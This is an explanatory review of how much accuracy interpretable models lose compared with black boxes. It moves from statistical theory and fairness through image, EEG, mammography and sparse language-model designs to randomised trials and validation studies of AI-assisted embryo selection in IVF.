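Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy offer a more neutral analysis in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020). They treat interpretability as a restriction on which models can be used, without defining it, and divide a model's expected error on new cases into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model allowed. Estimation error is the extra error that arises because the analyst, working from a limited sample, may not pick that model.

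A restriction can never reduce the approximation error, because the best model may be among those it excludes. But it often reduces the estimation error, for which standard theory gives an upper limit roughly proportional to

√(capacity / number of past cases),

where capacity measures how many different patterns the allowed models can fit. Suppose the best complex model has an error of 20% and the best readable one 22%. In a small sample, estimation might add five points to the first and one point to the second, so the readable model wins by 23% to 25%. With 100 times as much data, the additions would shrink to about 0.5 and 0.1 points, and the complex model would win by 20.5% to 22.1%.

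On this analysis, a simple model may match a complex one only while data are scarce. The argument from noise has the same weakness, because analysts switch to simpler models when they have too few cases to fit complex ones reliably. Rudin (2025) goes further and writes that complex neural networks can't make progress on noisy problems. TabPFN-3's success on credit data counts against this, since loan defaults are noisy. Its pretraining probably reduces estimation error without restricting the model.

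Dziugaite and colleagues also describe a case in which requiring an interpretable model increases computing time but doesn't reduce accuracy. A lender might refuse anyone who meets all the conditions on at least one of three lists. Even when a rule of this form fits the data perfectly, no algorithm can always find it in a reasonable time if a widely held conjecture is true. An algorithm can efficiently find a rule that makes the same predictions if it can write the rule as a long series of three-part conditions. With 20 yes-or-no variables, there are 64,000 such conditions to consider, so the result may be very hard to read. Real datasets are often easier than this worst case.

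Some patterns can't be captured by any small tree. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) proved that there are only three possibilities when a tree of simple questions is used to imitate a given classifier. The classifier may be impossible to imitate closely. It may be possible to imitate, but with no limit on how deep the tree must be. Or a tree of some fixed depth may be enough, whatever the data and however close the match has to be.

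A circle illustrates all three. Suppose the classifier labels points inside the circle "yes" and points outside it "no". If the tree can split only on a point's height, it can't imitate the circle, because two points at the same height may lie on different sides of the edge. If it can split along any straight line, it can enclose the circle in a polygon, but it needs more and more sides as the points crowd towards the edge. If no points lie in a strip around the circle, one polygon that fits within the strip is always enough. So the assumption that a simple model lies close to every complex one holds in some cases and fails in others. But the tree, like a surrogate model, has to imitate a fixed classifier for every possible set of data, which is harder than predicting noisy outcomes in one dataset.

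### Simple rules and disadvantaged groups

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue that simplicity can reduce fairness as well as accuracy. In their model, a simple rule groups people who share certain features and gives each person the group's average score. Fewer members of the disadvantaged population have the features that go with high scores, but people with the same features are equally qualified whichever population they belong to. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every simple rule that groups people of different ability, there is a more complex rule that selects better applicants and more people from the disadvantaged population.

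In one example, a college stops reading admissions essays. Suppose 200 applicants have the same grades, and those with strong essays have an 80% chance of graduating while the others have a 40% chance. Strong essays come from 60 of the 100 advantaged applicants and 30 of the 100 disadvantaged ones. Without the essays, the college predicts a 58% chance of graduating for every applicant. If it fills 30 places by lottery, it admits about 15 disadvantaged students, and about 58% of everyone admitted will graduate. If it instead reads the essays and admits the 30 disadvantaged applicants who wrote strong ones, the expected graduation rate is 80%.

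Dropping the essays also gives a college a reason to discriminate. The average chance of graduating is 64% for advantaged applicants and 52% for disadvantaged applicants, so a college that can't see the essays could improve its predictions by marking down every disadvantaged applicant. Doing this wouldn't improve the predictions of a college that reads the essays.

The example also shows a limit of the theorem. If the college read the essays and drew lots among all 90 applicants with strong ones, the graduation rate would rise to 80%, but only about 10 of the 30 places would go to disadvantaged students, fewer than before. The college can improve both results only by treating the two populations differently, which many decision-makers are not allowed to do.

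Kleinberg and Mullainathan's definition of "simple" covers short decision trees and rule lists, but not a GAM that uses every variable and can give each applicant a different score. They also assume that the complex rule can use each applicant's true chance of success. A college would have to estimate this chance from past students, and if it had data on only a few, the complex rule might do worse than the simple one. The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement, so a lender or a court would have to measure it on its own data.

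## How much accuracy do interpretable models lose on images and other raw data?

The argument from noise doesn't apply to most images or text, where the right answer is often nearly certain. Rudin accepts that extremely complex neural networks dominate in both areas. Researchers who want interpretability on raw data have therefore kept the complex part of the network that extracts features and made the part that uses those features readable. On several image and signal tasks, the accuracy of these networks is within a few percentage points of the matching black box's, and sometimes higher. The readable network was clearly less accurate at predicting breast cancer from mammograms, and no readable language model competes with the best black boxes.

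### Why rules over pixels don't work

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. An algorithm like CORELS could search them for a rule that anybody could follow, such as "if the red value of pixel 9,214 is above 180, predict a cardinal". But if the camera moves slightly to the left, that pixel shows a different part of the bird, or a leaf. Even when the prediction was correct, the rule would not give a reason that a birdwatcher could assess.

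A rule about a red crest would make sense, but "red crest" isn't one of the 150,528 numbers, so something has to compute it first. Convolutional networks do this kind of work by sliding small filters over the image, layer after layer, to produce a coarse grid in which each cell holds a few hundred numbers describing one region. In an ordinary image classifier, those numbers mean nothing to people, and the network can combine them in any way that helps it classify the image. Prototype networks and concept bottleneck models restrict how the network can combine them.

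### Comparing a bird with stored examples

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built ProtoPNet, a prototype network that identifies 200 species of bird. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells.
2. The network compares every cell with its stored prototypes, ten for each species. Each prototype is the description of one region of a training photograph, such as the head of a particular red-bellied woodpecker.
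3. For each prototype, it keeps only the best match, which it scores as log((*d*² + 1)/(*d*² + ε)). Here *d* is the distance between the two descriptions, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when they are identical.
4. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each species. The species with the highest total wins.

In one of the paper's examples, the head of the bird in a new photograph matches a stored woodpecker head with a score of 6.499, and its wing matches a stored wing with a score of 4.392. If both weights are 1, these matches give the red-bellied woodpecker 10.891 points. If the best matches for two prototypes of another species scored 2.1 and 1.8, with the same weights, that species would get only 3.9 points from them. The user sees a box around the bird's head, the stored head next to it and the score, so the result resembles a scoring system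 whose items are pictures.

Training first adjusts the network so that each photograph has a region close to some prototype of its own species and none close to the prototypes of other species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest region from a real photograph of that species, so that people can look at it. Finally, it refits the weights between prototypes and species, pushing those between a prototype and other species towards zero so that the network relies less on ruling out other species to identify a bird.

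Chen and colleagues attached this design to six standard networks and compared each with the same network without prototypes. These are the shares of cropped bird photographs that each classified correctly:

| Underlying network | With prototypes | Black box | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 points |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
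| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

Adding prototypes raised the accuracy of the two weakest networks and lowered that of the other four by up to 3.5 percentage points. The best interpretable model was 2.1 points less accurate than the best black-box model. On a second dataset, with 196 types of car, the differences in accuracy were at most 3%.

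Adding up the scores of three prototype networks raised accuracy on the cropped birds to 84.8%, about the same as the best black boxes of the time. But this gives the user 30 prototypes per species instead of ten, and combining three black boxes would probably have raised their accuracy too. The gap was larger on uncropped photographs, where the combined network reached 80.8% and the best black box reached 86.5%. Image networks have improved a lot since then, so these figures are better evidence of how much accuracy the design loses than of how accurate either kind of model is now.

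### Predicting named concepts first

A concept bottleneck model predicts features that people have named and then predicts the outcome from those features alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to 36,369 knee X-rays in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their network scored ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then used the scores to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3.

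Here is an invented version with two features:

grade = 0.1 + 0.7 × narrowing + 0.5 × bone spurs.

If the network scores narrowing at 2 and bone spurs at 1, the grade is 0.1 + 1.4 + 0.5 = 2.0. A radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image can set its score to 0, which lowers the grade to 1.5. A black-box model has no such score to correct. Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections using the radiologists' recorded scores. Correcting two of the ten features reduced the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

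They also tested the design on 11,788 photographs of the same 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape:

| Model | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, both steps trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Bottleneck, steps trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Black box | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Black box trained to predict the concepts as well | 0.425 | 16.2% |

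On the knees, both bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary black box, but they had been trained on the radiologists' scores for the ten features and the black box had not. The last row of the table removes this advantage, and the difference on the knees almost disappears. On the birds, the same comparison increases the better bottleneck model's accuracy loss from 2.4 points to 3.7.

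The knee task suits bottleneck models unusually well because radiologists determine the grade from these same features. With the extra labels, a bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the X-rays did as well as the black box trained on all of them. In other fields, somebody would have to choose the concepts and then label thousands of images with them.

Named concepts may offer some protection against confounders. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, in the training images, then switched the backgrounds for the test. The black box misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. A given wing colour occurs in many species, and so on many backgrounds, which makes the background a poor clue to the colour. A concept that was correlated with the background would not give this protection.

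### Brain recordings and mammograms

The best result for an interpretable network in medicine comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022), Barnett, Guo and colleagues trained a prototype network to distinguish seizures, four other potentially harmful patterns and everything else. They had 50,697 recordings from 2,711 intensive-care patients and tested the network on about half of the patients. Its AUC was between 0.80 and 0.96, depending on the pattern, and it did significantly better than the black box SPaRCNet on seizures and the other four harmful patterns.

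This comparison favoured the readable network, because its feature extractor started from SPaRCNet's trained weights and was then trained further. The black box might also have improved with the same further training. On 1,500 recordings from another hospital, the readable network's average AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.85, though that hospital had a very different mix of patterns.

Noise may partly explain why the interpretable model lost no accuracy here. Two experts who looked at the same recording agreed on the pattern only 52% of the time. EEG is raw data, but its noise makes it more like data on loan defaults than photographs of chairs. According to *ProtoEEGNet* (2023), a related network also rivals the leading black box at detecting the brief discharges that are a sign of epilepsy, whereas older interpretable methods for that task were slower or less accurate.

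Mammography gave a worse result. Mirai is a black box that predicts from a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, whether a woman will develop breast cancer in the next few years. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, replaced most of it with a single readable idea: the risk is high where the left and right breasts differ. They tested both models on 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients:

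| Prediction | AsymMirai (readable) | Mirai (black box) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer within one year | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Cancer within five years | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Both differences are statistically significant and neither is small, although Donnelly and colleagues call the performance similar. Under the assumptions used earlier for the hospital fall score, the one-year difference means about 43 more mistakes per 1,000 women. Donnelly and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.92 for three-year predictions in patients for whom AsymMirai highlighted the same tissue year after year. That group had only 183 patients, so the result is weak evidence about the other 99.8%.

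Still, a single comparison between the left and right breasts recovers a remarkable amount of Mirai's performance. The rest may depend on signs that nobody has named. Experts assigned the knee grades and EEG patterns by looking at the same image or recording as the network, so an interpretable model could use the features they relied on. Labels such as a cancer that appears four years later, or a pregnancy after an embryo transfer, record later outcomes instead of an expert's reading of the image. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because there are so few tasks to compare.

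### How much of these networks can people read?

Both designs leave the feature extractor unchanged. AsymMirai keeps Mirai's deep-learning front end, according to RSNA's *Researchers Develop Deep Learning Model to Predict Breast Cancer*. A radiologist can see where the network finds a difference between the breasts, but not what kind of difference it is. In Koh and colleagues' knee model, even the step from the ten features to the grade used a small neural network rather than a weighted sum. When they replaced it with a weighted sum, accuracy barely changed, but correcting the features helped less, and they could not explain why.

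In a prototype network, two image patches are "similar" if the lists of a few hundred numbers that represent them are close together. The network may match two patches because of their colour, their texture or the blur behind the bird, but the user sees only two pictures and a score. The box around the matching region is approximate, because the program draws it by enlarging a 7 by 7 map, and each cell of that map can depend on pixels well outside the box. Chen and colleagues found that some prototypes showed only background, and they could detect and remove these automatically.

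Later researchers tried to make the matches clearer. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) applies a separate method to explain ProtoPNet's prototypes after training, although ProtoPNet was meant to need no post-hoc explanation. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) changed the network so that several patches illustrate each prototype. If the patches show different body parts in the same shade of blue, the user can infer that colour is what matters. They report comparable accuracy, so the main drawback is that users have more pictures to look at. Users still have to guess what the patches have in common, and they may guess wrong.

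Concept bottlenecks have a different weakness, called leakage. Suppose a network scores cardinals 0.86 for "red breast" and robins 0.81. Both scores mean yes, but the second step can use the difference to tell the species apart. The score then carries information about the species beyond whether the breast is red, so a user who reads "red breast" gets a false account of the prediction.

Koh and colleagues' results show signs of this. When they train both steps together, a number λ sets how much concept accuracy counts relative to outcome accuracy. With a very low λ on the knee X-rays, replacing the network's feature scores with the radiologists' true ones made the grades slightly worse, which shouldn't happen if a score for bone spurs measures only bone spurs. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that its own results also depend heavily on λ.

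One repair is to train the second step on the true concepts, so it can't learn to use hidden signals in the scores. On the birds, this raised the error from 19.9% to 24.0%. Some of the increase may have occurred because the second step was trained on perfect concepts but then had to use the network's imperfect ones. A milder change is to convert each score to a probability before passing it on. This raised the error to 22.4% but made corrections work better. The most accurate bottleneck model may therefore be one whose scores don't faithfully represent the named concepts.

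Accuracy also falls when the list of concepts is incomplete. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a strict bottleneck may discard information that the task needs. Hybrid versions add a channel without named concepts, and training discourages the network from relying on this channel or encoding known concepts in it. The channel can recover accuracy, but users can't interpret the information that passes through it.

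### Language models with mostly zero weights

Language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Almost all of them are transformers, neural networks in which each position in a text can draw on other positions. In an ordinary, dense transformer, nearly every neuron connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights, keeping fewer of them as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

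To see whether this made the models more readable, the OpenAI team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning a part of the network that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in dense models that predicted code equally well.

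The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark. Working out a circuit like this took a researcher about a day.

Researchers also found a fault in one model by reading its circuit. The model decided how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this error when tested, as did dense models of similar ability.

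Sparse models, whose weights are mostly zero, need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of comparable ability. For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as a possible route to models that are both capable and readable. But Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

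Small circuits can also mislead. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from February 2026, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. It then searched for a circuit that did a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for an accuracy above 95%, compared with about ten for choosing between "he" and "she". The search can evidently assemble a mechanism that the full model doesn't use. The replication set nodes outside the circuit to zero instead of to their average, which gives smaller circuits and may make them less faithful. The fault lies in the search for circuits, so the result doesn't show that sparse training fails.

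Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights rather than circuits. They set one weight to zero, noted where the predictions changed, had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. The rule held up reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training clearly helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description that works.

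An approach that takes less compute is to limit how many neurons are active at once. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on short children's stories and let only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main block respond to any token. They tested whether a written description of a neuron could distinguish passages that activate it from passages that don't. The descriptions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model that predicted equally well and 50% for guessing. The dense model needed only 1,024 neurons per layer, so the more readable model used eight times as many. Nobody has shown that this tradeoff works in a large model.

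### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe it as a concept bottleneck model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used a program to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. Just before the output, the model splits its internal state into named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. The score of each possible next token is exactly the sum of their contributions.

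On seven standard tests, Steerling averaged 51.6%, while six open models of similar size scored between 48.2% and 67.3%. Madsen and colleagues stress that the other models had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. After training to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 33.6% on six tests, while five other models scored between 27.9% and 55.4%. Steerling was about 12 points below the other models' mean after this training, compared with about 6 points before it.

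Because the amounts of computation differ so much, these scores can't show how much of the gap is due to interpretability. A better test in the same paper compares small models trained on the same data with and without the concept layer. Adding the layer only slightly changed how quickly predictions improve with computation. This suggests that the layer doesn't harm predictions more as models grow, although the smallest models make a poor baseline because the concept layer accounts for most of their parameters.

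It is less clear how much of Steerling people can read. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 89% of the size of the contributions to each prediction, but this figure includes concepts that have no names. For each token, the model uses up to 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed ones. Also, the network that decides which concepts are present is an ordinary transformer with billions of weights. The newest model in the comparison dates from early 2025, so someone who needs the abilities of a current language model has no readable option.

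## What have trials and validation studies of embryo selection found?

Afnan and colleagues wanted randomised trials before clinics used any model, interpretable or not, to choose embryos. Researchers have since reported two trials of neural networks. Both compared a network with embryologists, so neither tested whether an interpretable model would do as well. The larger trial did not establish whether the network was about as good as standard grading or worse. In retrospective studies, networks, embryologists and simpler formulas score similarly.

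### The iDAScore trial

iDAScore is the neural network that Berntsen and colleagues compared with KIDScore, the logistic regression on hand-recorded features. It turns 128 time-lapse images of an embryo into a score between 1.0 and 9.9. Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF*, tested it at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe on 1,066 women under 42, each with at least two early blastocysts on day 5.

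An embryologist graded each patient's embryos, chose one under a fixed written scheme and recorded the choice. A computer then assigned the patient to a group. In the control group, the clinic transferred the embryologist's choice, while in the other it ran iDAScore and transferred the embryo with the highest score. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was in which group.

| Result of the first transfer | iDAScore | Embryologists | 95% interval for the difference |
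|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical pregnancy | 248 of 533 (46.5%) | 257 of 533 (48.2%) | −7.7 to 4.3 points |
| Live birth | 212 of 533 (39.8%) | 232 of 533 (43.5%) | −9.9 to 2.2 points |

The trial mainly tested whether the network was "noninferior", meaning that its clinical pregnancy rate was not lower by more than a margin fixed in advance, here five percentage points. The observed difference was −1.7 points, with an interval from −7.7 to 4.3. Because the interval extends below −5, the trial did not show noninferiority, and the network could be reducing pregnancies by more than seven per 100 patients. Because the interval also extends above zero, the trial did not show that the network was worse either.

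In a side study of 38 patients, the network did save about three minutes per patient. Choosing from a patient's whole set of embryos took an average of 21 seconds with iDAScore and 208 seconds by hand.

Vitrolife, which makes iDAScore and the incubators that film the embryos, paid for the trial. Its employees helped design the trial and write it up, but independent organisations collected and analysed the data.

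### Why 1,066 patients were too few

When they planned the trial, Illingworth and colleagues expected a pregnancy rate of 35.4% with standard grading and assumed that the network would raise it by five points. A trial sized on that assumption has little chance of success if the two methods are equally good. With 533 patients per group and a pregnancy rate of 48.2%, the standard error of the difference is

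√(2 × 0.482 × 0.518 / 533) ≈ 3.1 points,

so the interval extends six points either way. Its lower end stays above −5 only if the network happens to come out at least one point ahead. If the methods were equally good, that would happen about 37% of the time.

Illingworth and colleagues partly blame the unexpectedly high pregnancy rate. But even at the rate they had expected, the trial would have had only about a 40% chance of showing that the network was within the margin, so their optimism about the network mattered far more. They estimate that if the network is 1.7 points worse, a trial would need about 7,800 patients to show that it is within the margin.

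The two methods also agreed so often that a large difference was unlikely. In the iDAScore group, the network picked the embryo that the embryologist had already chosen in 344 of 523 patients (66%). These patients would have received the same embryo in either group. To raise the overall rate by five percentage points, the network would have to raise the rate in the remaining third by almost 15 points.

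The widest gap between the groups appeared among patients whose clinic froze all their embryos and transferred one later. Their pregnancy rate was 49.5% with iDAScore and 61.3% with the embryologists' choice. After fresh transfers, the rates were 48.1% and 44.5%. The gap in the freeze-all group may be due to chance, but Illingworth and colleagues also speculate that iDAScore gives higher scores to embryos that cope less well with freezing. If a points table had produced the same gap, embryologists could have looked for a feature that earns points but is linked to poor survival after thawing. With iDAScore, they would first have to guess which feature to examine.

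The trial also gives some evidence on the concern that a model might select for sex. Boys made up 53.5% of births in the iDAScore group and 58.6% in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the trial had only 444 births, far too few to detect a small shift.

### Trials of simpler methods, and a newer network

Embryologists in the control group graded embryos by eye and ranked them using a written scheme. Anyone can read such a scheme, but it was not an interpretable machine-learning model, because no program had fitted it to past outcomes.

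Trials of simpler algorithms have also used embryologists' grading as the comparison. Illingworth and colleagues cite two, one of KIDScore and one of an earlier algorithm for three-day-old embryos, and neither changed the rate of continuing pregnancies. *Clinical outcomes among three embryo incubation and selection methods in the study* (2024), from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, reports live birth rates of 33.7% when staff used the scores from a time-lapse system, 36.6% when they left the embryos undisturbed but graded them in the usual way, and 33.0% with conventional incubators and microscopes. These differences were not significant either.

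One trial compared a black box with embryologists and another compared a readable formula with them, and neither found a clear winner. This is weak evidence that the two models are equally good, because an indirect comparison carries the uncertainty of both trials. Lee and colleagues write that black boxes have done worse than more interpretable models in emerging evidence on embryo selection. iDAScore and KIDScore performed almost equally well on the transferred embryos in Berntsen and colleagues' study, which does not support this claim.

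The second trial of a neural network, LOTUS, had a more favourable result. It included 442 patients at seven American clinics and showed noninferiority for clinical pregnancy, according to *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization*. The network scored still images, so clinics did not need time-lapse incubators. The result comes from a conference report, and the review rates its risk of bias as high.

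LOTUS was also an easier test for the software than the iDAScore trial, in which the highest score determined the choice of embryo. trials.co's *Evaluation of the Alife Hera System as an Adjunctive Tool* describes the software as an aid for ranking embryos already judged suitable for transfer, and names its maker, Alife Health, as the sponsor. An embryologist who can ignore a bad score is unlikely to do much worse than one who never sees it. With 442 patients, about half of them pregnant, the confidence interval for the difference in pregnancy rates would extend about nine percentage points either way, so LOTUS must have used a wide noninferiority margin or found a higher pregnancy rate with the software.

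### Looking back at old transfers

Retrospective studies can include far more embryos because researchers only have to score old images and look up what happened. *Towards Automation in IVF* (Cimadomo, Chiappetta and colleagues, 2023) tested iDAScore on embryos from a clinic in Rome that had not contributed to its training. Among 808 transfers of embryos with normal chromosomes, the AUC for live birth was 0.66 for iDAScore and 0.64 for the embryologists' grades, with almost completely overlapping confidence intervals. The embryologists' grades were better at telling chromosomally normal embryos from abnormal ones, with an AUC of 0.66 against 0.60, but iDAScore was not trained for that task.

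Cimadomo and colleagues then simulated using iDAScore to set the order of transfer for 202 patients who had at least two normal embryos and at least one birth. It would have led to a birth earlier in 15% of cases and later in 3%. In another 29%, the effect is unknown because the embryologists' first choice had produced a baby and the clinic had not yet transferred the embryo iDAScore ranked first. The simulation therefore included all of the embryologists' mistakes but missed most of iDAScore's. If the untransferred embryos failed as often as the average transfer in the study (55%), iDAScore would have delayed a birth in about 19% of cases, more than the 15% in which it would have led to an earlier one. Cimadomo and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

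iDAScore also gave higher scores to embryos that developed faster and to those whose cells the embryologists had graded better. It had evidently picked up much of what embryologists already look for. If most of its information lies in features that people can name, a readable model built on those features should lose little accuracy, though nobody can be sure without building one.

The most direct comparison with people is a quiz in *Evaluating the concordance between AI-based and conventional embryo selection* (Wygocki, Gilewicz and colleagues, 2026). It used 1,681 pairs of blastocyst images. Clinics had transferred both embryos in each pair, but only one had succeeded. Twenty embryologists and a neural network called EMBRYOAID had to identify the successful one. The share of correct answers estimates the AUC.

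| | All 1,681 pairs | 444 pairs where success meant a live birth |
|---|---|---|
| EMBRYOAID | 70.1% | 67.6% |
| Individual embryologists | 64.2% to 68.9% | 60.4% to 67.4% |

In the other 1,237 pairs, success meant only a positive pregnancy test. The network's lead was statistically significant against 14 of the 20 embryologists. A majority vote of all 20 was right in 69.5% of pairs, which is not significantly different from the network's accuracy. Embryologists with decades of practice did no better than beginners.

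The quiz is limited as evidence about clinics for several reasons. The embryologists saw only one still image of each embryo, while in the laboratory they can look repeatedly. Some of the researchers work for the network's developer. The two embryos in a pair came from the same clinic but not necessarily from the same patient, so detecting signs of the mother's age could have helped either the embryologists or the network.

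The network's 2.5-point lead over the average embryologist would also have only a small effect on pregnancies. Suppose a patient has two blastocysts, each with a 45% chance of success. The choice matters only if exactly one of them would succeed, which happens for 49.5% of such patients. The network would then raise the pregnancy rate of first transfers by 0.025 × 49.5, or about 1.2 points. A trial would need about 50,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting that. The gain would be larger with more embryos to choose from, but smaller if one patient's embryos are more alike than those of different patients, as Gleicher, Gayete-Lafuente and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why the hypothesis of embryo selection in IVF/ICSI must finally be reconsidered*.

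### Why a better order does not mean more births

Tran and colleagues' point about the order of transfer sets a ceiling on what even a perfect ranking can do. Suppose a couple has three frozen embryos with chances of 50%, 40% and 20%, and the clinic transfers them one at a time until one leads to a birth. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of a birth is

1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.4)(1 − 0.2) = 76%.

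The order of the factors doesn't matter, so the ranking affects only how long the couple waits. They need 1.8 transfers on average if they start with the best embryo and about 2.3 if they start with the worst.

Gleicher and colleagues conclude from this that selection beyond basic grading can at most shorten the time to pregnancy by a few months, and only for patients with many good embryos. Dirican (2026), in *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026*, similarly concludes that studies could find that a better ranking reduces the time to pregnancy, the number of transfers per birth or the rate of miscarriage per transfer, but not that it increases the total number of births.

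The argument assumes that couples continue after a failed transfer. If a quarter of couples give up after each failure, the chance of a birth in the example is about 68% with the best embryo first and about 58% with the worst first. Some couples do stop because IVF is expensive and distressing, and the order matters a good deal for them. The argument also assumes that the clinic keeps the same embryos whatever scores the model gives them. In the iDAScore trial, an embryo that did not meet the laboratory's usual criteria for freezing could still qualify with a good score. If a model led clinics to discard viable embryos, there would be fewer births, and a trial that followed only the first transfer would not detect this.

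The ceiling applies to both interpretable and black-box models, so the choice between them matters less. A less accurate interpretable model would mostly mean more failed transfers, longer waits and higher bills for couples, rather than a lower chance of having a child, as long as they could afford to continue.

### Predicting a couple's chance from clinical records

Other IVF models use records such as the woman's age, hormone levels and number of eggs to predict whether treatment will lead to a birth. These models can help a couple decide whether to start treatment or try again, but they are little help in choosing an embryo, because most of these facts are the same for all of a couple's embryos. The records are tabular data, for which an interpretable model is easy to build.

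Shahzad, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data*, reviewed 48 studies of such models. In the 20 that gave an AUC for logistic regression on the same data, the best machine-learning model had a higher AUC, by a median of 0.028. Pooling the 16 with enough information gave a gain of 0.056 (95% interval 0.017 to 0.090), which would raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81.

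The pooled figure is hard to trust because researchers usually compared the best of several tuned models with a single untuned regression. Shahzad and colleagues also judged 40 of the 48 studies to be at high risk of bias and seven at unclear risk. The only study at low risk tested its models on later patients and found an AUC of 0.69 for the machine-learning model and 0.68 for a form of logistic regression.

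A study of the British fertility register found an even smaller gap, with AUCs of 0.794 for a neural network and 0.791 for logistic regression. It used a subset in which half the treatments had succeeded, far more than in practice. This rebalancing distorts the predicted probabilities, but it should affect both models' AUCs in much the same way, so the small gap is probably real.

Some other studies reported AUCs above 0.97, which Shahzad and colleagues read as a sign of leakage. One model intended for use before treatment included the number of embryos transferred, which nobody knows at that stage. A reader could catch an error like this from a list of the inputs, without understanding how the model works. Models intended for use before treatment had a pooled AUC of 0.715, compared with 0.910 for models with no stated stage of use.

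In one study of 8,389 treatments, adding information improved predictions more than using a more complex model did. The AUC rose from 0.678 before treatment to 0.731 just before transfer, while combining several models added at most 0.006 to the AUC of the best single model. Couples also need the predicted percentage to be right, but only four of the 48 studies reported the calibration slope, a standard check on whether predictions are too extreme or too cautious.

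### EmbryoProfiler: readable measurements, unreadable score

In 2021, Afnan and colleagues proposed an interpretable embryo model in which a short scoring system would combine measurements that an embryologist can check. *EmbryoProfiler* (Knittel, Warchol and colleagues, 2026) implements most of that model.

Their system works on time-lapse images from a hospital in Tel Aviv. Neural networks outline the cells in each image, identify the stage of development and estimate how much of the embryo has broken into fragments. The system uses these results to measure features such as the time of each cell division, the evenness of the cells and the growth of the blastocyst. An embryologist can correct the measurements. In one case the software had counted three pronuclei, the structures that carry the parents' genes, which would have ruled the embryo out. The third was a bubble in the cell, and the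 user changed the count to two.

The last step differs from the 2021 proposal. XGBoost combines the measurements with facts about the patient, including the mother's age, and gives a score from 0 to 100. SHAP then divides the score among five groups of features, such as timing and fragmentation, and the screen shows a bar for each. The classifier is a black box with readable inputs and a post-hoc explanation, although Knittel and colleagues call it interpretable. They warn that SHAP values can change substantially after a minor change in one feature, and that a bar does not measure how good that aspect of the embryo is.

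EmbryoProfiler therefore has the checkable measurements of the 2021 proposal, but not a score whose calculation users can follow. An embryologist can find and fix a wrong measurement, which would help if a camera were faulty, as Afnan and colleagues feared. But the screen doesn't show how many points a slow second division takes off the score, or whether the deduction is the same for every embryo.

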